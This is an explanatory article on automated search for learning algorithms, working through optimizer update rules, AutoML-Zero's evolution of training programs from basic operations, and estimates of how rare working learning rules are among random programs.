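# Automated Discovery of Compact Learning Algorithms by Program Search and Meta-Learning

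## What does it mean to search for a learning algorithm?

Automated discovery of learning algorithms is a branch of machine learning in which a computer searches for procedures that train models. A learning algorithm is a rule for changing a model's parameters in response to data so that the model performs better. People designed nearly all the learning algorithms now in use, through calculus, intuition and trial and error. Since the late 1980s, some researchers have tried to automate this design work. A computer proposes rules, trains models with each one, measures how well the models perform, and keeps the best rules. These rules can be very short, and the one that trains most of today's language models fits in fewer than ten lines of code.

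### One step of learning, in numbers

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A straight line, one of the simplest models, predicts y as wx + b, where the parameters are the slope w and the intercept b. Suppose the data are three points, (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 5), and the line starts with w = 0 and b = 0. It predicts 0 everywhere and misses the points by 2, 5 and 5. The loss combines these errors into one number that training is meant to reduce. Here it is the mean of their squares, (4 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 18.

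The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. For a line and a squared loss, calculus gives twice the average of (prediction − target) × x for the slope, and twice the average of (prediction − target) for the intercept. At the starting point these come to

slope: 2 × (−2×1 − 5×2 − 5×3) / 3 = −18

intercept: 2 × (−2 − 5 − 5) / 3 = −8

Both are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the slope becomes 0.9 and the intercept 0.4, and the loss drops from 18 to 3.98. After a few hundred repetitions, the line is close to 1.5x + 1, which has the lowest loss of any line on these points, 0.5.

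Training a language model repeats this step with billions of parameters and a loss that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Each step uses a noisy estimate of the gradient, computed from a small random batch of data by backpropagation, which carries the error backwards through the layers of the network.

### Three rules and how long they are

The update rule is the part of a learning algorithm that determines how each parameter changes at each step, and an optimizer is an update rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) gives a general form in which an optimizer takes the current parameters, the gradient and whatever it has stored from earlier steps, and returns new parameters. Much of the difference between optimizers is in what they store.

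Gradient descent stores nothing. Writing w for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, the whole rule is

w ← w − ηg

Momentum keeps a running sum u of past gradients, in which older ones fade by a factor β at every step:

u ← βu + g

w ← w − ηu

On the line above, the second gradient for the slope is −8, so plain gradient descent would raise the slope by another 0.4. Momentum with β = 0.9 also adds 0.9 times the earlier gradient of −18, so it raises the slope by 0.05 × (0.9 × 18 + 8) = 1.21, to 2.11. That overshoots the best value of 1.5, and later gradients bring it back. The extra speed helps when the loss is shaped like a long narrow valley, where plain gradient descent is slow.

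AdamW stores two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). At step t it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m′ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v′ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

w ← w − η(m′ / (√v′ + ε) + λw)

The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v′ cancels the scale of the gradient. On the first step of the line example, m′ / √v′ is −18/18 for the slope and −8/8 for the intercept, so both parameters move by η even though the slope's gradient is more than twice the size of the intercept's.

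The last term, λw, is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step. Common implementations of Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, added the decay to the gradient, so the division by √v′ weakened it for parameters with large gradients. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) created AdamW by moving the term outside the division, and reported a 15% relative improvement in test error on image recognition.

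In Python the three rules look like this:

```
def gradient_descent(w, g, lr):
    return w - lr * g

def momentum(w, g, u, lr):
    u = 0.9 * u + g
    return w - lr * u, u

def adamw(w, g, m, v, t, lr):
    m = 0.9 * m + 0.1 * g
    v = 0.999 * v + 0.001 * g**2
    m_hat = m / (1 - 0.9**t)
    v_hat = v / (1 - 0.999**t)
    w = w - lr * (m_hat / (sqrt(v_hat) + 1e-8) + 0.01 * w)
    return w, m, v
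```

Learning rules are compact in this sense. A more exact measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a stated language. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched over programs built from 45 mathematical functions. In such a language, naming one function takes about 5.5 bits, and its arguments and constants take more. The language has to be stated because a program's length depends on what the language provides. The code above receives g already computed, and without built-in backpropagation it would have to be longer to do the same work. A short program can still be hard to find, since every extra bit doubles the number of possible programs.

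AdamW is also the standard that a discovered rule has to beat. Ranganath describes it as still the reference optimizer for language models. But according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), evidence from large pretraining runs favours Muon, which trains models of several billion parameters at roughly twice AdamW's compute efficiency. Like AdamW, Muon was designed by people, but it updates each weight matrix as a whole rather than each weight separately.

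### The inner loop and the outer loop

A search for learning rules has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model with one candidate rule, and the outer loop changes the rule based on the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the loops by their data, with the inner loop using the examples of one task and the outer loop using a set of tasks.

We can add a very small outer loop to the line example by having it try three learning rates. One step with a rate of 0.01 leaves a loss of 14.3, and a rate of 0.05 leaves 3.98. A rate of 0.2 overshoots so badly that the loss rises to 26.5. The outer loop keeps 0.05, which improves the training without changing the form of the rule. If the loop could also replace the expression ηg with something else, it would be searching for a learning rule.

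In symbols, the outer loop looks for the rule r that minimizes

L₁(θ₁(r)) + L₂(θ₂(r)) + … + L_M(θ_M(r))

where θᵢ(r) stands for the parameters that rule r produces on task i, and Lᵢ measures how good they are. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, write the same two-level problem with θᵢ as the best parameters for the task. Real searches stop the inner loop after a limited number of steps, so they reward rules that get far within that limit. The formula also shows where the cost comes from: every candidate needs M training runs before the outer loop has a score for it.

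*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) classifies the methods of a related field by their search space, search strategy and way of estimating performance. A search for learning rules requires choosing all three, plus a test on tasks not used in the search.

A search can find only the algorithms in its space of candidates. Elsken and colleagues point out that using prior knowledge to shrink this space makes the search easier but introduces a human bias that may exclude unfamiliar designs. If the only candidates are updates of the form ηg, with different values of η, the search can find only gradient descent. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) is near the other end of the range, because it searches over whole programs made of basic mathematical operations.

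The search then needs a method for proposing candidates. Random search, the usual baseline, draws each candidate independently and keeps the best. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies good ones with random changes and discards others. If the rule is a set of continuous numbers, gradient descent can also adjust them. A language model can write candidates as code after receiving the scores of earlier ones. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with several others.

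The tasks used for scoring must take little compute, because the outer loop runs them so often. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, small training problems that stand in for the large one they care about. The proxy tasks can be far smaller than the target task. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained their update rule on four image-classification tasks with 8 by 8 pixel images. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task they estimate to be a million times larger.

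The final test matters because of that gap. In ordinary machine learning, a model generalizes if it does well on new examples. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* that in meta-learning the examples are themselves training problems, so a learning rule generalizes if it does well on new problems. This is called meta-generalization. In meta-overfitting, the opposite, a rule improves on the proxy tasks while getting worse on larger or different ones.

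A small experiment by Radi and Poli, in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, shows how misleading a proxy score can be. They evolved rules for networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, which backpropagation cannot train because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The search scored each rule on XOR, a two-input problem where the right output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Radi and Poli then tested the rules that did well on a three-input version, parity, where the output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. The three rules they report each trained the network in all 20 attempts on both problems, but on four-input parity they succeeded 20, 5 and 0 times. Success counts on the two easier problems therefore gave no indication of which rule would work on the harder one. Radi and Poli also chose the best rule's learning rate by experiment for each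 task, from 2.35 on XOR to 0.42 on four-input parity.

### Code or network weights

The result of a search can take two forms. Symbolic search produces readable code or a formula, like the functions above. Numerical meta-learning fixes the form of the rule in advance and adjusts its numbers over many training runs, usually producing a set of network weights. Such a rule is called a learned optimizer when a neural network receives the gradient and outputs the parameter change. Rezk and colleagues observe that gradient descent is the special case in which the network just multiplies the gradient by −η.

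The two forms differ greatly in length. The learned optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, with two layers of 20 units each. Counting its connections gives about 5,000 weights, whereas AdamW has a handful of constants. Chen and colleagues chose programs partly because program length gives them a measure of complexity, and they expect simpler programs to transfer better to new tasks. Programs are also easier to analyse.

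Numerical search also has practical advantages. Goldie and colleagues explain that candidates with the same network structure all go through the same sequence of computations, so one graphics processor can evaluate many of them in parallel. This is hard with symbolic programs because each has a different sequence. The two approaches can also be combined by training a network as the learning rule and then searching for a short formula that imitates it.

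Architecture search and hyperparameter tuning also have an outer loop, but they do not search for a new learning rule. Architecture search varies a network's layers and the connections between them, while ordinary gradient methods train the weights. Hyperparameter tuning adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Yao (1999), in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, already listed architecture design and the adaptation of learning rules as separate uses of evolution. The mathematical distinction is less sharp, however. *A Bridge Between Hyperparameter Optimization and Learning-to-learn* (2017) shows that gradient-based hyperparameter tuning and learning an optimizer share one two-level formulation. They differ in how much of the rule the outer loop may change, and a learned optimizer with thousands of adjustable numbers can express rules that no setting of the learning rate would give.

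### Early attempts, and the question they leave

Researchers proposed searching for learning algorithms before computers were powerful enough to do it well. Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed systems that apply their learning strategies to those same strategies, so that better ones evolve, and then better ways of improving them. Schmidhuber built a simple self-extending language to test this, but conceded that the results showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the available machines were far too weak. David Chalmers evolved rules for single-layer networks and recovered the delta rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the error times the input, the same product as in the line example. Chalmers's search could adjust only the numbers in a rule of fixed form. *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning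 rule* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1994) let the form vary as well. It used genetic programming, the evolution of formulas or programs, to find a local rule, one that uses only quantities available at the connection it changes, for a network of four neurons. The best rule resembled backpropagation with the derivative cubed, and it beat backpropagation on the chosen tasks. Radi and Poli were not very impressed, because the search had received only the ingredients of backpropagation, which pushed it strongly towards rules of that type, and because the test covered one very specific problem.

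Their objection applies well beyond 1994. This reference is about how much search it takes to find a short rule that learns well, and the number of candidates tried is only part of the answer. In one architecture-search comparison that Elsken and colleagues cite, random search reached about 4% error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and evolution reached about 3.5%. Real and colleagues attribute such narrow margins to search spaces that people had already filled with good designs. A quick success may mean that good learning rules are common, or that the people who designed the search space had already done most of the searching.

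## How did AutoML-Zero evolve learning algorithms from basic arithmetic?

AutoML-Zero was designed to leave people as little of that searching as possible. Earlier searches for learning rules usually started with a neural network and varied only how its weights were updated. Real and colleagues at Google supplied neither a network nor gradients, so their 2020 system had to build the whole algorithm, including the model, its initial values and its training procedure, from mathematical operations taught in school.

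### Programs with three functions

Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once to set starting values, Predict produces an output for one example, and Learn changes the stored values once the right answer is available. The functions share a small memory with numbered slots for single numbers (s0, s1 and so on), vectors (v0, v1) and matrices (m0, m1). An instruction such as s3 = s0 − s1 specifies an operation, the slots it reads and the slot it writes to.

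AutoML-Zero builds programs from 65 operations, one of which does nothing. Real and colleagues chose them by imagining a school curriculum that stops just short of calculus. The operations cover arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors, matrices, and some statistics, such as means and random draws. None of them takes derivatives, so a program that trains by gradient descent must compute the gradient with its own instructions.

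To score a program on a task, the system clears the memory and runs Setup. For each training example, it writes the features into v0, runs Predict and reads the prediction from s1. It then writes the correct answer into s0 and runs Learn. After the last training example, it runs only Predict on a separate set of validation examples and measures how good the predictions are. A program's score in the search is its median result over all the tasks it trained on.

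Gradient descent for a straight line takes six instructions in this language:

```
def Setup():
    s2 = 0.1            # learning rate

def Predict():
    s1 = dot(v0, v1)    # features times weights

def Learn():
    s3 = s0 - s1        # error
    s3 = s2 * s3
    v2 = s3 * v0
    v1 = v1 + v2        # new weights
```

For the point (2, 5) from the earlier example, v0 is (2, 1), where the 1 lets the second entry of v1 serve as the intercept. With v1 at zero, the prediction is 0 and the error is 5. Learn scales the error to 0.5, multiplies it by the features to get (1, 0.5) and adds the result to v1. The next prediction for this point is 2.5, which halves the error. Apart from a constant factor, this is the earlier gradient step applied to one point at a time.

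Although the program is short, random search found one this good only about once in ten million draws, even after Real and colleagues restricted the search space to the operations and lengths such a program needs. They therefore relied on evolution.

### One cycle of evolution

AutoML-Zero searches for programs using regularized evolution, which Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) developed for designing network architectures in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. The search keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 programs, which all start out empty in the main experiment. In each cycle, it removes the oldest program, then picks ten of the rest at random and selects the best as the parent, a step called a tournament. It then copies the parent, randomly mutates the copy nine times out of ten, and adds it to the population as the youngest member.

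The mutation can take three forms. It can insert or delete one instruction, with deletion twice as likely as insertion to keep the programs from growing too long. It can replace all the instructions in one function with random ones. Or it can change a single argument, such as the slot an instruction reads. If the argument is a constant, the search multiplies it by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 and flips its sign one time in ten.

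A larger tournament makes the search greedier. With a tournament of one, every program is equally likely to become a parent and the search is close to random. Nearly all the offspring come from the current best program when the tournament is very large.

Ageing removes the oldest program, even when it is the best, to limit the effect of noisy training scores. The older form of tournament selection removes the worst program in the sample, so a candidate that trained well once by luck can stay for the whole experiment and leave many copies. With ageing, a design survives only by passing from parent to child, and it has to train well again each time. Real and colleagues proposed this explanation as a conjecture in 2018 and supported it with a toy search in which noise was the only difficulty and ageing did better. In their architecture experiments, evolution was ahead of reinforcement learning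 early on and level with it after 20,000 models.

### Making each trial cheap

Much of the engineering in AutoML-Zero went into speed. With small tasks, a single processor core got through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second.

Many mutations don't change what a program does, for instance when a new instruction writes to a slot that no other instruction reads. To catch such duplicates, the system runs each new program for ten training steps and ten validation steps on fixed examples and turns the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches one of the 100,000 in a cache, the system reuses the old score. This made the search about four times as fast. The duplicate still joins the population, because an instruction that has no effect now may matter after the next mutation. Reusing scores weakens the protection that ageing provides, because exact copies of a program can inherit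 its lucky score without a new trial.

Another fivefold gain came from hurdles, which stop a program's evaluation partway through if it hasn't reached a minimum accuracy. The minimum is the 75th percentile of the population's distinct accuracies, so it moves with the population and saves about three quarters of the computation however good the programs have become.

The search also ran on many processors at once, each with its own population. In a step called migration, each process sent 50 programs to a central server every 100 to 10,000 evaluations and received 50 others, drawn at random from all the processes. For variety, half of the processes scored their programs on images of handwritten digits instead of photographs.

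Real and colleagues tested these additions one after another, running each version 30 times on 1,000 processes. A run counted as a success if its best program beat a plain neural network, which scored 75.0% on the same kind of task.

| Search method | Average accuracy of the best program | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic evolution | 70.3% | 0% |
| With migration | 70.7% | 0% |
| Also with duplicate detection | 72.4% | 13% |
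| Also with handwritten digits | 72.9% | 27% |
| Also with hurdles | 73.8% | 53% |

Success depended just as much on the amount of hardware. The full method succeeded in 10% of runs with 100 processes and in none with 10.

### A program that reinvented backpropagation

Real and colleagues first checked whether the search could find a neural network on tasks that a neural network was certain to solve, before trying it on real images. They generated the answers with "teacher" networks of the form y = u · max(0, Mx), where M is a random 8 by 8 matrix and u is a random vector. They gave the search only the inputs and answers.

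The conditions made the search easier. Programs could use only the 14 operations that occur in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and Setup, Predict and Learn had fixed lengths of 21, 3 and 9 instructions. Each of Predict's three instructions therefore had only three possible operations. The programs also started as random code rather than empty functions.

One of the programs that came out is below, with readable names in place of the memory slots:

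```
def Setup():
    W = gaussian(-1e-10, 9e-9)    # first-layer weights
    rate = 4.1
    q = gaussian(-0.033, 0.01)    # second-layer weights

def Predict():
    h = dot(W, x)
    r = maximum(0, h)
    p = dot(r, q)

def Learn():
    on = heaviside(h)             # 1 if a unit is active, else 0
    err = y - p
    step = rate * err
    dq = step * on
    dh = dq * q
    dW = outer(dh, x)
    W = W + dW
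    q = q + dq
```

Setup fills both layers with small random weights, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a given mean and spread, and sets the learning rate. The first line of Predict multiplies the input by the first-layer weights. The second replaces negative values with zero, a standard neural-network operation called ReLU, and the third combines the results into one prediction.

To see how Learn works, suppose there are two inputs, x = (1, 2), and two hidden units, and that the first-layer weights give h = (2, −2). Then r = (2, 0), and with q = (0.5, 0.5) the prediction is 1. Suppose also that the right answer is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1.

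The first line of Learn marks which units were active, here (1, 0). The next two compute the error, 1, and scale it to 0.1. The line for dq assigns this change to the active unit's second-layer weight, giving (0.1, 0). Multiplying by q then carries the error back through the second layer, giving each hidden unit's share, (0.05, 0). The outer product multiplies each share by each input, so the two weights into the first unit change by 0.05 and 0.1, and those into the second stay the same. After both layers are updated, the prediction for the same input is 1.35, closer to 2.

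This is exactly backpropagation for the first layer, but only an approximation for the second. The true gradient for a second-layer weight is the error times the unit's output, which is 2 here, so exact gradient descent would have changed the weight by 0.2. The evolved program uses only whether the unit was active, not the size of its output. This still moves each weight in the right direction, which was good enough for the search to keep the program.

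The number of tasks determined whether the evolved programs learned. When Real and colleagues scored programs on a single task, the search found the teacher's prediction formula and wrote the teacher's weights into the program as constants, which worked because the right weights never changed. When a program had to work on many tasks, up to 100, each had a different teacher. No fixed set of weights could fit them all, so programs that computed the weights from the examples scored better. Without varied tasks, a search for learning algorithms will return a program that solves only the problem it was given.

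### From empty programs to image classification

In the main experiment, Real and colleagues removed most of the simplifications that had made the search easier. Programs started empty and could grow to 21 instructions in Setup, 21 in Predict and 45 in Learn. Predict and Learn could each use 58 different operations. Each task was to distinguish two of the ten classes of object in CIFAR-10. Of the 45 possible pairs, 36 were used for the search and 9 for choosing among the resulting programs. To keep the tasks small, a random matrix reduced the 3,072 numbers in each image to between 8 and 256. Each run used 10,000 processes.

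Real and colleagues report that, in one run, ideas appeared in much the same order as a student might learn them. Linear models with fixed weights came first, then a flawed version of gradient descent, which later mutations soon repaired, and then a series of refinements.

AutoML-Zero compared the best program from each of 20 runs with a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. On pairs of classes held back from the search, 13 of the 20 programs did better than the network. It then adjusted the single best program's constants for full-size images and tested the program against two baselines. It tuned the baselines with as much computation as it had used in total to search for and tune the evolved program.

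| Two-class tasks from | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The search had never used the last three datasets, so the lead is not specific to CIFAR-10. However, it is only a lead over simple methods. AmoebaNet-A, a network that Real and colleagues had evolved in 2018 from ready-made convolution layers, misclassified only 3.34% of CIFAR-10 images on the full ten-class task.

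The winning program has no hidden layer. It makes two noisy versions of the input x by adding and subtracting a random vector u, and then combines them through a matrix of weights W:

a = x + u and b = x − u

o = aᵀWb

The program turns the output o into a probability p. The second formula, called bilinear, is a weighted sum of products of pairs of features. Logistic regression uses only the features themselves, so it cannot account for two features that matter in combination.

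Real and colleagues describe the weight change as a unit vector, the gradient g = (y − p)abᵀ divided by its length. In their raw code, however, the divisor leaves out the error y − p, so a larger error still makes a larger change.

The last ingredient is a form of weight averaging, a known way to smooth out the noise of individual training steps. The program keeps a running sum of all the weight matrices it has had during training and uses this sum for its final predictions. The sum gives the same classifications as an average. The program has no instruction for checking whether training is over, so it switches to the sum indirectly. Predict ends by copying the sum into the slot for the current weights, and Learn undoes this the next time it runs. During training the two functions alternate, so the copy has no effect. During validation Learn never runs, so every prediction from the second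 example on uses the sum.

Real and colleagues tested each part of the program by removing it and retuning the remaining constants. Removing the accumulated weights lowered validation accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, more than twice the program's lead over the two-layer network. The drop was 1.46 points without the bilinear form, 1.20 without the normalized gradient and only 0.16 without the noise. Two other pieces of code had looked interesting but did nothing useful.

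### Changing the tasks

Real and colleagues tested whether changing the tasks would predictably change what evolves. They started populations from the two-layer network above and gave them tasks with three kinds of difficulty. Each experiment had 30 runs and 30 control runs.

A network trained on only 80 examples may memorize them. In 8 of the 30 runs with this little data, the search made memorizing harder by adding random noise to the hidden units just before the ReLU, a technique known as a noisy ReLU. None of the control runs, which used 800 examples, produced it. This suggests that scarce data favors the technique, although most of the runs with 80 examples did not produce it.

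When programs could go through the data only 10 times, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training, which lets a program take large steps at first and small ones near the end. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 runs did so. One of the programs uses a single instruction that replaces the learning rate with its arctangent at every step. A person would be unlikely to write it this way, but it needs no additional constant. Starting from 0.37, the rate falls to about 0.12 after 100 steps and to about 0.014 after the full 8,000.

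In the third experiment, the programs had to choose among all ten classes. In 24 of 30 runs, they computed the learning rate from the average of the weight matrix, which they never did with two classes. Real and colleagues could not explain why this helps. That makes it perhaps the most interesting of the three adaptations, since any practitioner would have recognized the other two.

### Where the approach stopped

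In their July 2020 announcement, Real and colleagues called the work preliminary and acknowledged that it had not yet produced a fundamentally new algorithm. This was partly because the programs' language handles one example at a time and has no loops. It cannot express convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image, or batch normalization, which rescales values using the statistics of a group of examples. Deep networks are possible in principle, but the search would have to find the code for each layer separately because a program cannot reuse one layer's code for the next.

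Moving evolved programs to larger tasks caused a different problem, which Real and colleagues named hyperparameter coupling. An algorithm is easy to tune for a new dataset when each setting is a visible constant, but some evolved programs computed their learning rate from something else, such as the length of a vector, because that happened to give a good value on the search tasks. Going from 16 features to 3,072 can make such a length about 14 times larger, and accuracy then collapses. Real and colleagues repaired these programs by finding the line responsible and replacing it with a constant, which took a lot of time. Hyperparameter coupling is a form of meta-overfitting that a person can see and fix, because the search produces code.

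The evolved programs were also hard to read because they were full of instructions that did nothing or cancelled one another. An automatic analysis removed instructions that could not affect the prediction. To understand the remaining code, the researchers looked for fragments that reappeared in independent runs, deleted them to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see whether it rose. These tests were good at identifying useful fragments, but people had to decide which fragments were worth testing.

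### What followed

Some later work tried to speed up this kind of search. *AlphaEvolve* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2021; unrelated to Google DeepMind's later system of the same name) evolved programs that predict stock returns. It removed useless instructions before running a program and made the fingerprint from the remaining code, so it could detect duplicates without any training. In one comparison, the search processed 309,700 candidates, including those it discarded without running, compared with 19,500 when it used predictions as fingerprints. *AlphaEvolve* also added operations for comparing related stocks and started from a formula written by an expert. Starting from an empty program also worked, but it never gave the best result in any round.

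Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, including Real, studied duplicate detection further in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023). The paper notes that the 2020 work had not controlled for overfitting, so it was unclear whether the technique was responsible for the better final programs. The group compared searches with and without it, using the same amount of compute, and tested the resulting programs on new data. In the AutoML-Zero space and two others, the searches with duplicate detection were faster and their results at least as good. The paper also explains why a fingerprint has to include validation steps. AutoML-Zero can evolve code that has an effect only in validation, as the accumulated weights do, and a fingerprint from training alone would not capture that effect.

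AutoRobotics-Zero, introduced in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023), is the clearest example of enlarging the search space. It adds memory for whole numbers, which programs can use to pick out entries of a vector, and up to six functions that evolve along with the main program. The main program calls such a function only if one number is smaller than another, so it can switch between pieces of code as it runs. These additions provide some of what AutoML-Zero's original language lacked, although the functions cannot call each other.

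The programs had to keep a simulated four-legged robot walking after one leg, chosen at random, suddenly went limp. They received no signal that anything had broken and no reward while they ran. The best program coped with the loss of any leg, in fewer than 40 lines and with 608 parameters. Under the control of either of two neural networks, with more than 2,500 and 9,000 parameters, the robot fell over in most cases. Only searches with the additional functions produced a program this robust, and it took 20 runs to get one. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart whose physics kept changing, the evolved programs did better when the change was sudden, but a recurrent network did at least as well when it was gradual. Kelly and colleagues evolved controllers, not methods for learning from labelled data, so their work does not show whether function calls would have let AutoML-Zero reach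 deeper networks.

Other successors kept the symbolic search but narrowed its target. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) searched for loss functions that train game-playing and control agents, and *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) evolved short programs for computing mathematical functions. Chen and colleagues used a similar search space in the work that led to Lion, but replaced AutoML-Zero's fixed-size vectors and matrices with arrays of any shape so that the resulting programs could train full-size models. *RecRSI* (2026), a paper on discovering recommendation algorithms, traces systems in which a language model writes the candidate programs back to AutoML-Zero. Random mutation, the simplest part of AutoML-Zero, has changed the most in those systems.

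## How rare are working learning rules among possible programs?

Random mutation can find a good program only if good programs are fairly common, or if a chain of slightly better programs leads to one. The most direct way to measure how common they are is to generate programs at random and count how many work.

### Counting the programs that work

Real and colleagues estimated how rare working learning rules are in AutoML-Zero on very easy tasks. Each task had 1,000 training examples with eight random features, and the label was a weighted sum of the features, in some versions with a constant added. They generated programs from random instructions, tested them all, and called a program acceptable if its average error was lower than that of a hand-written program that fits a linear model by gradient descent. The number of acceptable programs divided by the number tested estimates the density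 of acceptable algorithms.

As noted earlier, good programs for linear regression made up 1 in 10⁷ of those with the right length and only the necessary operations. Real and colleagues report that good programs for other trivial tasks can be as rare as 1 in 10¹².

Such figures are easier to compare in bits. Every yes-or-no choice a blind search must get right halves its chance of success, so a density of 1 in N corresponds to log₂ N bits. One in 10⁷ is about 23 bits, and one in 10¹² is about 40. At 10,000 programs per second, AutoML-Zero's top speed on one processor core, a blind search takes 17 minutes on average to find a 23-bit target and three years to find a 40-bit one.

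By a rough count, choosing the right operations accounts for at most 8 of the 23 bits. The linear program's Learn function has four lines, each with a different operation. Picking one of four operations for each line gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations, or 8 bits, and at least one combination works. The other 15 or more bits come from choosing the right memory slots and a usable learning rate.

Like description length, the density depends on the language. In AutoML-Zero's main experiment, each line of Learn could use 58 operations instead of 4. If none of the extra operations could replace the right ones, those four lines would take another 15 bits to specify, and the same gradient descent program would be about 44,000 times as rare. The number of bits measures the information that a blind search has to supply by luck, after the people who designed the language and the task have supplied the rest.

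Random search found no acceptable program once the labels came from small neural networks instead of linear formulas. If none of N random programs succeeds, the density of acceptable programs is very likely below 3/N, but it could be lower by any amount.

### Why the number of programs is misleading

Chen and colleagues, whose search for optimizers led to Lion, estimated the size of their space instead of its density. Their formula for the number of possible programs is

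n_p = n_f^l × n_v^(n_a × l)

where n_f is the number of functions, n_v the number of variables, n_a the average number of arguments per statement and l the number of statements. With 45 functions, 10 variables, 2 arguments and 10 statements, this gives

45¹⁰ × 10²⁰ ≈ 3 × 10³⁶

or 121 bits. Each additional statement multiplies the total by 4,500, which is 12 bits. The formula also leaves out the constants and the choice of variable that stores each result. Even so, 10,000 cores testing 10,000 programs per second each would need about 10²¹ years to try them all.

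However, a search doesn't need to find one particular program, because a huge number of programs do the same thing. Renaming a temporary variable or swapping two lines that don't depend on each other changes nothing. Lines that have no effect add even more equivalent programs. Suppose a rule needs only five statements. In a ten-statement program, the other five can be almost anything, as long as they don't interfere, and the five needed statements can occupy 252 sets of positions. By the same rough count, about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁵ ten-statement programs contains the rule. That is 53 bits, less than half the number needed to specify one particular ten-statement program.

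Theory and experiments both support this. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that when a universal computer runs random programs, the probability of a given output is 2^(−K), up to a constant factor, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it (Scholarpedia, *Algorithmic probability*). So all the longer programs with the same output add only a constant factor. Langdon, who studies genetic programming, reports that above a certain program length, the share of programs that compute each function hardly depends on the length. Langdon and Poli (1998) randomly sampled programs for a standard test problem and found that the density of perfect solutions changed only slowly with program size.

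Chen and colleagues also sampled their space directly, testing over 2 million random programs on a low-compute proxy task. The best was still much worse than AdamW. By the 3/N rule, programs as good as AdamW are very likely rarer than 1 in 670,000, or 19 bits. This limit is weaker than it may seem, because a sample of that size would probably also have missed AutoML-Zero's linear programs, which occur once in 10⁷ programs.

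In five runs of their evolutionary search, each covering 300,000 programs, 89.1% of the candidates matched one that the search had already scored, so the cache cut the computation about tenfold. Towards the end of the runs, 69.8% of the statements in the programs had no effect on the output. Both percentages rose during the search, and evolved programs are mostly close relatives, so we can't infer from them how much duplication a random sample would contain.

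### Why evolution needs fewer attempts

Real and colleagues compared evolution with random search using the same total number of programs. They divided evolution's share into runs of 10,000 programs and counted at most one success per run, because a successful program can leave many copies. This put evolution at a disadvantage, but on linear regression it still succeeded once in about 2 million programs. That made it 5 times as efficient as random search, a saving of just over 2 bits. The advantage grew as acceptable programs became rarer, and evolution succeeded on the neural network tasks, where random search had found nothing.

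Real and colleagues attribute the difference to stepping stones, which are partial solutions that score better than nothing. Suppose a rule needs five particular statements, and each has a 1 in 4,500 chance of appearing. A blind search has to get all five at once, which takes about 4,500⁵, or 2 × 10¹⁸, attempts. If each correct statement improves the score by itself, evolution can find and keep them one at a time, which takes about 5 × 4,500 = 22,500 attempts. Most real problems are somewhere in between, because some statements are useful only in combination.

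The linear task has stepping stones of this kind. Suppose the six-instruction program for gradient descent computes the error as `s3 = s0 - s2` instead of `s3 = s0 - s1`, subtracting the learning rate, rather than the prediction, from the label. If the learning rate is 0.001, the result is almost exactly the label. The program then adds about 0.001 × label × features to the weights for each example, and after 1,000 examples the weights are close to the true ones. Its typical error is about a tenth of that of a program that always predicts zero. Evolution would keep this program, although it is not gradient descent.

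Replacing s2 with s1 turns the faulty program into gradient descent but makes it worse at first, because with a learning rate of 0.001, 37% of the initial error remains after 1,000 examples. Raising the rate to 0.004 would reduce this to 2%. Raising it before replacing s2 doesn't help, because the faulty program then overshoots. Evolution therefore has to go through a worse program to reach the better one, which it can do only if the worse one happens to win a tournament before it is removed for age.

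Redundant code can prepare for later mutations, as in AutoML-Zero. Chen and colleagues allowed it in the Lion search because each mutation there changes only one statement. For example, a mutation might insert a line that computes the sign of the momentum. The line doesn't affect the score while its result is unused. If a later mutation makes the update use that result, the rule changes substantially in one step, without a bad intermediate version.

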